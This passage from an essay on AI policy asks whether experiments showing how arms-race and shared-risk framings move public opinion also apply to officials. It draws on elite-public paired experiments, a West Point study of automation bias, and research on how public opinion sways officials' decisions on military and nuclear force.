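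OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a larger rise among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%). The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but comparing two years can't separate its effect from that of other events in between. The answers are at least three years old and concern domestic rules.

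The officials were least sure about international questions. About a quarter said they didn't know how AI would affect international conflicts (26%) or the chance of a war between great powers (24%). Only 30% felt informed enough to make decisions about AI. Some of these officials will later run for Congress, and those who haven't yet decided whether AI makes war more likely may be easier to sway, in either direction, than a Washington specialist who has argued about China for 20 years.

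## Whether results from ordinary respondents hold for decision-makers

No published experiment seems to have tested how competing descriptions of AI affect sitting officials' support for racing and cooperation. Anyone predicting how officials would react has to reason from experiments with other people or on other topics.

A description of AI can affect policy by persuading officials or by persuading the public. A defence minister who hears that her country is losing an AI race may become more supportive of racing, as a voter might. If the message doesn't persuade her, it may still persuade her voters, and she may then do what they want. The first effect depends on whether officials respond to messages as the public does, and the second on whether public opinion changes what officials do.

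### The same experiments on officials and the public

Political scientists sometimes run the same randomised experiment on both ordinary people and "elites", a broad category that includes current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer gathered 26 such studies and compared how 162 treatments, mostly messages or scenarios, affected the two groups.

*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that effects on elites and the public differed significantly in 39 of the 162 comparisons (24%). If the two groups always reacted identically, chance would still produce about eight significant differences, so some of the 39 are probably real. After a correction for the number of tests, 19 remained significant (11.7%). Kertzer concluded that the size of the two groups' responses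 did not differ significantly 88% of the time.

Similar effects in officials and the public are encouraging for researchers who can only reach the public, but many of the experiments could have missed a large difference. Suppose 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public take part, with each group split evenly between a message and a comparison text. Researchers could reliably detect a difference between the message's effects on the two groups only if it were at least about 0.6 standard deviations. If the message moved the public by 0.15 standard deviations and officials by 0.5, the experiment would probably find no significant difference.

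Guntermann and Lenz also looked at which treatments had worked. They first removed 23 effects that they thought didn't belong. Twelve came from a newspaper op-ed study whose researchers had never expected an op-ed on one issue to change opinions on another. They then pooled similar treatments within each study, which left 90 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Number | Effects differed | Differed after correction |
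|---|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 24% | 12% |
| After the removals and pooling | 90 | 36% | 23% |
| Of those, the public reacted significantly | 28 | 46% | 43% |
| Of those, elites reacted significantly | 30 | 63% | 63% |

If nobody notices a message, it affects neither group, and Kertzer's method counts officials and the public as agreeing. Effects differed between officials and the public in only 7% of cases where neither group had reacted significantly, compared with 63% where both had.

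The higher figures probably exaggerate the disagreement between the groups, because significant effects from small samples tend to be overestimates. Guntermann and Lenz also describe the 28 treatments that moved one group and the 30 that moved the other as strikingly few out of 139, but they seem to have counted them after pooling had reduced the total to 90. If so, about a third of the treatments moved each group, rather than about a fifth.

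Even so, people who want to apply a finding from ordinary respondents to officials usually choose one in which the message worked, and in those cases the two groups differed fairly often. A significant difference may mean only that one group moved further in the same direction, but sometimes the groups disagree about the direction. In Steven Rosenzweig's study of political violence, ordinary people expected voters to reject candidates who supported violence, whereas elites thought that supporting it might, if anything, help those candidates.

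### Who officials are and what they know

Officials' opinions might differ from the public's because of what they have learned at work, or because their social backgrounds are unusual. To separate these explanations, Kertzer compared how 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public answered 1,504 matched questions in 12 rounds of surveys between 1975 and 2018.

The correlation between officials' and the public's answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After adjusting for demographic differences between the groups, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986, so the 2016 correlation must have at least doubled. Much of the apparent gap seems to reflect the demographics of people who become officials, and members of the public of the same age and background might give similar answers.

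However, the groups can disagree even when their opinions are highly correlated. If leaders were 20 points more favourable than the public to every proposal, the correlation would be perfect. Adjusting for demographics that include education can also remove part of the effect of expertise, since people acquire much of their expertise by studying. And these comparisons are of existing opinions, so they provide little evidence about who would change their mind after reading a message.

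Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' answers in the comparison conditions of the paired experiments, without adjusting for demographics. Exceptions to this similarity included a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, in which the two groups made very different decisions about the same foreign situation. Many of the paired experiments were about domestic politics. Curtis Bram later ran five more experiments on domestic politics and found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

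Researchers who can't recruit officials could at least choose or weight lay respondents to resemble them. An arms-race frame that has no effect on the public overall might still affect university-educated people in their fifties. Detecting that effect would require a large sample, because such people are a minority of most panels.

### Rank, consequences and secret information

Experiments on "elites" rarely include the people who would decide whether to sign an AI treaty. Town councillors and retired colonels count as elites, while busy ministers have little reason to answer a survey and may have an assistant fill it in. The share of effects that differed between elites and the public was somewhat lower in studies that questioned elites in person (19% after correction, against 23% overall), so assistants are probably not the reason that officials respond like the public.

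Surveys of American foreign-policy leaders have included ambassadors, agency heads and former deputy national security advisers, and some junior staff will later hold senior posts. This partly answers the complaint about rank. But promotion isn't random, and if presidents promote people with firm views on China, senior officials' views will be harder to change than those of the juniors who answered the survey.

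Respondents in these experiments also face no consequences for their choices. Someone who recommends an agreement with China in a survey loses nothing if China cheats, while a minister could lose her job and leave her country exposed. The comparison between the public and decision-makers is still fair, because both groups give hypothetical answers, but it doesn't show whether either would act the same way if the consequences were real. Real stakes could make officials read more carefully, which might strengthen the effect of a good argument and weaken that of a slogan.

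Decision-makers may also respond differently because they have access to classified information. Telling people that China is developing autonomous weapons may affect voters, but an intelligence chief would learn nothing new from it. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020), which reports an experiment on American foreign-policy elites, makes a similar argument about approval from international bodies. If the public uses that approval to judge whether a war is wise, elites may respond to it less because they are better informed.

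By this reasoning, a frame that works by giving people new information should affect officials less than the public, while one that works through a psychological bias might affect both. Guntermann and Lenz noticed that quite a few of Kertzer's treatments tested biases already known to affect both elites and the public. When they left these out, the share of effects that differed between the two groups rose from 23% to 30%. If the arms-race frame works because people hate the thought of losing a lead, it may affect even officials who know the secret details of China's programme.

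Advisers and official duties are harder to imitate in a survey. A minister's staff have usually chosen which facts about AI to show her, and professional pressure to sound hawkish may affect their choice. A defence ministry also has to plan for a hostile China, even if a speech about shared danger moves its minister. But these duties usually allow more than one answer, and ministers in the same government often disagree about China.

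Researchers could test some of these influences without recruiting ministers. They could give ordinary people a briefing book, assign each of them a department to represent, and have them argue before deciding. Randomly assigning the frame, the briefing and the discussion separately would show whether the frame still has an effect when people are also briefed and discuss the decision.

### West Point cadets and a machine's advice

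A recent study of military judgement about AI, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The aim was to find out whether future officers are prone to automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. A computer chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

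The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages seem to understate how readily people follow bad advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

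Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine. It appeared about equally common in both groups, at 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for cadets. But the AI's advice was right in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have counted every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as algorithm-averse.

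The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though military training may not be the cause. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets scored 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI did not remove the difference in bias, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and came from nine countries. The cadets answered in May 2025, were nearly all from one country's army, and earned a little course credit for taking part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

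Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to civilians of the same age and education. A researcher who had tested only those civilians would have wrongly concluded that such assurances don't affect future officers. The description did matter in the full public sample of 9,000, which included older and less educated people, so matching the civilians to the cadets made them a worse guide to the cadets' behavior on this point.

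None of this tests a threat frame, since the participants read nothing about losing a race to China and were not asked about military spending or treaties. A cadet who can catch a machine's mistakes might still want her country to build more machines than China. The experiment bears on a narrower claim, often part of the shared-risk frame, that officers will trust AI too readily and cause an accident. It suggests that careful users may trust AI too readily less often than tests on civilians imply. But cadets identifying aircraft in a classroom exercise face very different conditions from generals in a crisis, and an army can also cause accidents by ordering careful officers to follow a bad system.

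### When officials learn what the public wants

The evidence for the second route is more direct, because researchers have randomly assigned officials to read that the public supports or opposes a policy. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo did this with members of the Israeli parliament in *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*. When considering a crisis, members were more willing to use force if they read that the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage from defying the public.

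Other experiments also suggest that public opinion influences decision-makers. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites work by Chu and Recchia (2022) in which seeing public opinion data changed senior politicians' views on international issues. *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force, even though voters could not remove them.

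In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana and co-authors (2025) surveyed British parliamentarians, along with American and British government employees in policy roles, and varied the stated level of public support for a nuclear strike. High public support made these officials notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an enemy that had none. It had less effect on whether they endorsed retaliation.

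Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that public support also changed whether officials thought a national leader would order a strike, and made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible. This may be how public opinion influences unelected officials, since an adviser who expects the president to follow the public has little reason to recommend something the public hates.

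The weaker effect on retaliation suggests that public opinion matters most when officials have a real choice. After an attack, the enemy's action may determine how they respond. If AI policy works similarly, the public would have more influence over whether officials start a weapons programme or sign an agreement than over how they answer a Chinese AI attack on the power grid. Frames that changed public opinion before such an attack might matter more than those people heard during it. This inference comes from nuclear scenarios, and no one seems to have tested it with AI.

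For public opinion to influence officials, they must also expect voters to care about the issue. In experiments with Israeli and American voters, Tomz and his colleagues found that candidates' security policies mattered about as much as their economic policies, and far more than their gender, race or experience. But these voters were shown each candidate's positions. Outside an experiment, few voters will know their senator's position on inspecting Chinese data centres, and a senator who realises this has less reason to fear losing votes over it.

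Finally, officials have to know what the public thinks. The experiments told them, but outside the experiments they often guess badly. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 American foreign-policy leaders with 13,687 members of the public in seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. Across 24 questions, leaders tended to think the public was more isolationist than it was.

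The researchers explain this with a simple model of how people guess the views of others:

estimate = *D* × own view + (1 − *D*) × stereotype,

plus some random error, where *D* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar to themselves they think the others are. Suppose an official rates her own support for an international AI agreement at 80 out of 100, has a stereotype of the public at 40, and sets *D* at 0.25. She will guess that the public is at 50. If the true average is 65, most of her voters may be on her side while she believes that they are split.

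Leaders in a paired experiment also underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. If this holds for AI, a UN endorsement of a treaty could win over more voters than officials expect. The stereotype that voters are isolationist could also discourage racing, since an official who believes it may doubt that voters would pay to outpace China.

Most of the effects in framing experiments would barely change officials' support for a policy, even if those officials follow public opinion closely. Suppose officials are 20 points more likely to back a policy when they read that 70% of the public supports it rather than 30%. If the response is proportional, each additional point of public support raises support among officials by half a point. The share of Americans who favoured more military AI investment was three points lower after the Musk message, which would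 reduce support among officials by 1.5 points. Years of speeches might have a much larger effect, and so might a small shift that turned a minority into a majority.

### From a survey answer to a cabinet decision

DiGiuseppe and colleagues found in an experiment that news of other countries building lethal autonomous weapons made Americans more willing to build them, but did not detectably change their support for international limits. Suppose someone cites this result to predict that a president's cabinet will pay for an American version after learning that China has put such weapons into service. The table lists what that prediction assumes.

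| Assumption | Is there evidence? |
|---|---|
| The news really does raise public support | Yes, from that randomised experiment, and Horowitz reported a similar result earlier |
| The news is new to the cabinet | Doubtful, because intelligence reports have probably covered China's programme for years |
| Officials who hear it react as the public does | Some, from Kertzer's paired experiments, but not on AI weapons |
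| They would make the same choice with real money and lives at stake | None from these experiments |
| The effect survives advice, departmental duties and argument around the table | None from these experiments |
| The cabinet notices the change in public opinion and fears defying it | Some, from experiments on military force, though leaders often misjudge the public |

The second and third assumptions matter only if the news persuades cabinet members themselves. If they act because voters have changed their minds, it doesn't matter that they already knew about the Chinese weapons. The evidence for an effect through public opinion therefore has fewer gaps, and for autonomous weapons the change in opinion could be large enough to notice. Answers to Gallup's conditional question suggested a shift of about 14 points, though this was not a randomised experiment.

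The finding about cooperation is harder to apply to decision-makers. Survey respondents could support both the weapons and limits on them because they didn't have to carry out either policy. A cabinet can fund a weapon while it negotiates, but it can't keep the weapon if it signs a ban. News that made ministers more eager to build the weapon could therefore end negotiations over a ban, even if they liked the idea of a treaty as much as before.
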